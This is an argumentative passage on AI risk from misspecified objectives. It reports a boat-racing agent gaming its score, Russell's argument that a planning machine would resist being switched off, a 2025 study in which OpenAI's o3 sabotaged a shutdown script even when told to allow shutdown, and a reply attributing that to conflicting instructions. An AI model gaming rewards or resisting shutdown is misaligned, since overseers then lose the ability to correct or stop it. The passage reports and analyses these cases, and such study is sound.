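The main argument for concern is that training improves a number that may not measure what people want. This problem requires neither a human-like mind nor ill will, so Julia's history of the name and Gelin and Guilhem's doubt about hostility don't address it. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its score was on average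 about 20% higher than human players', although its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race.

This is funny in a game, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains in *Human Compatible* (2019) why it might become dangerous in a more capable system. A machine that can plan will predict that it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent that. The argument's weak point in 2020 was that hardly any system in everyday use planned this way. A program that predicts film ratings, for example, has no way to stop someone from switching it off.

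That objection is much weaker now that language models carry out long tasks on computers. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7.

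Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. The sabotage stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority. A drive to survive is therefore an unlikely explanation for o3's behaviour. The result is less reassuring about the risk Russell describes, because the machine in his argument resists shutdown only to finish its task.
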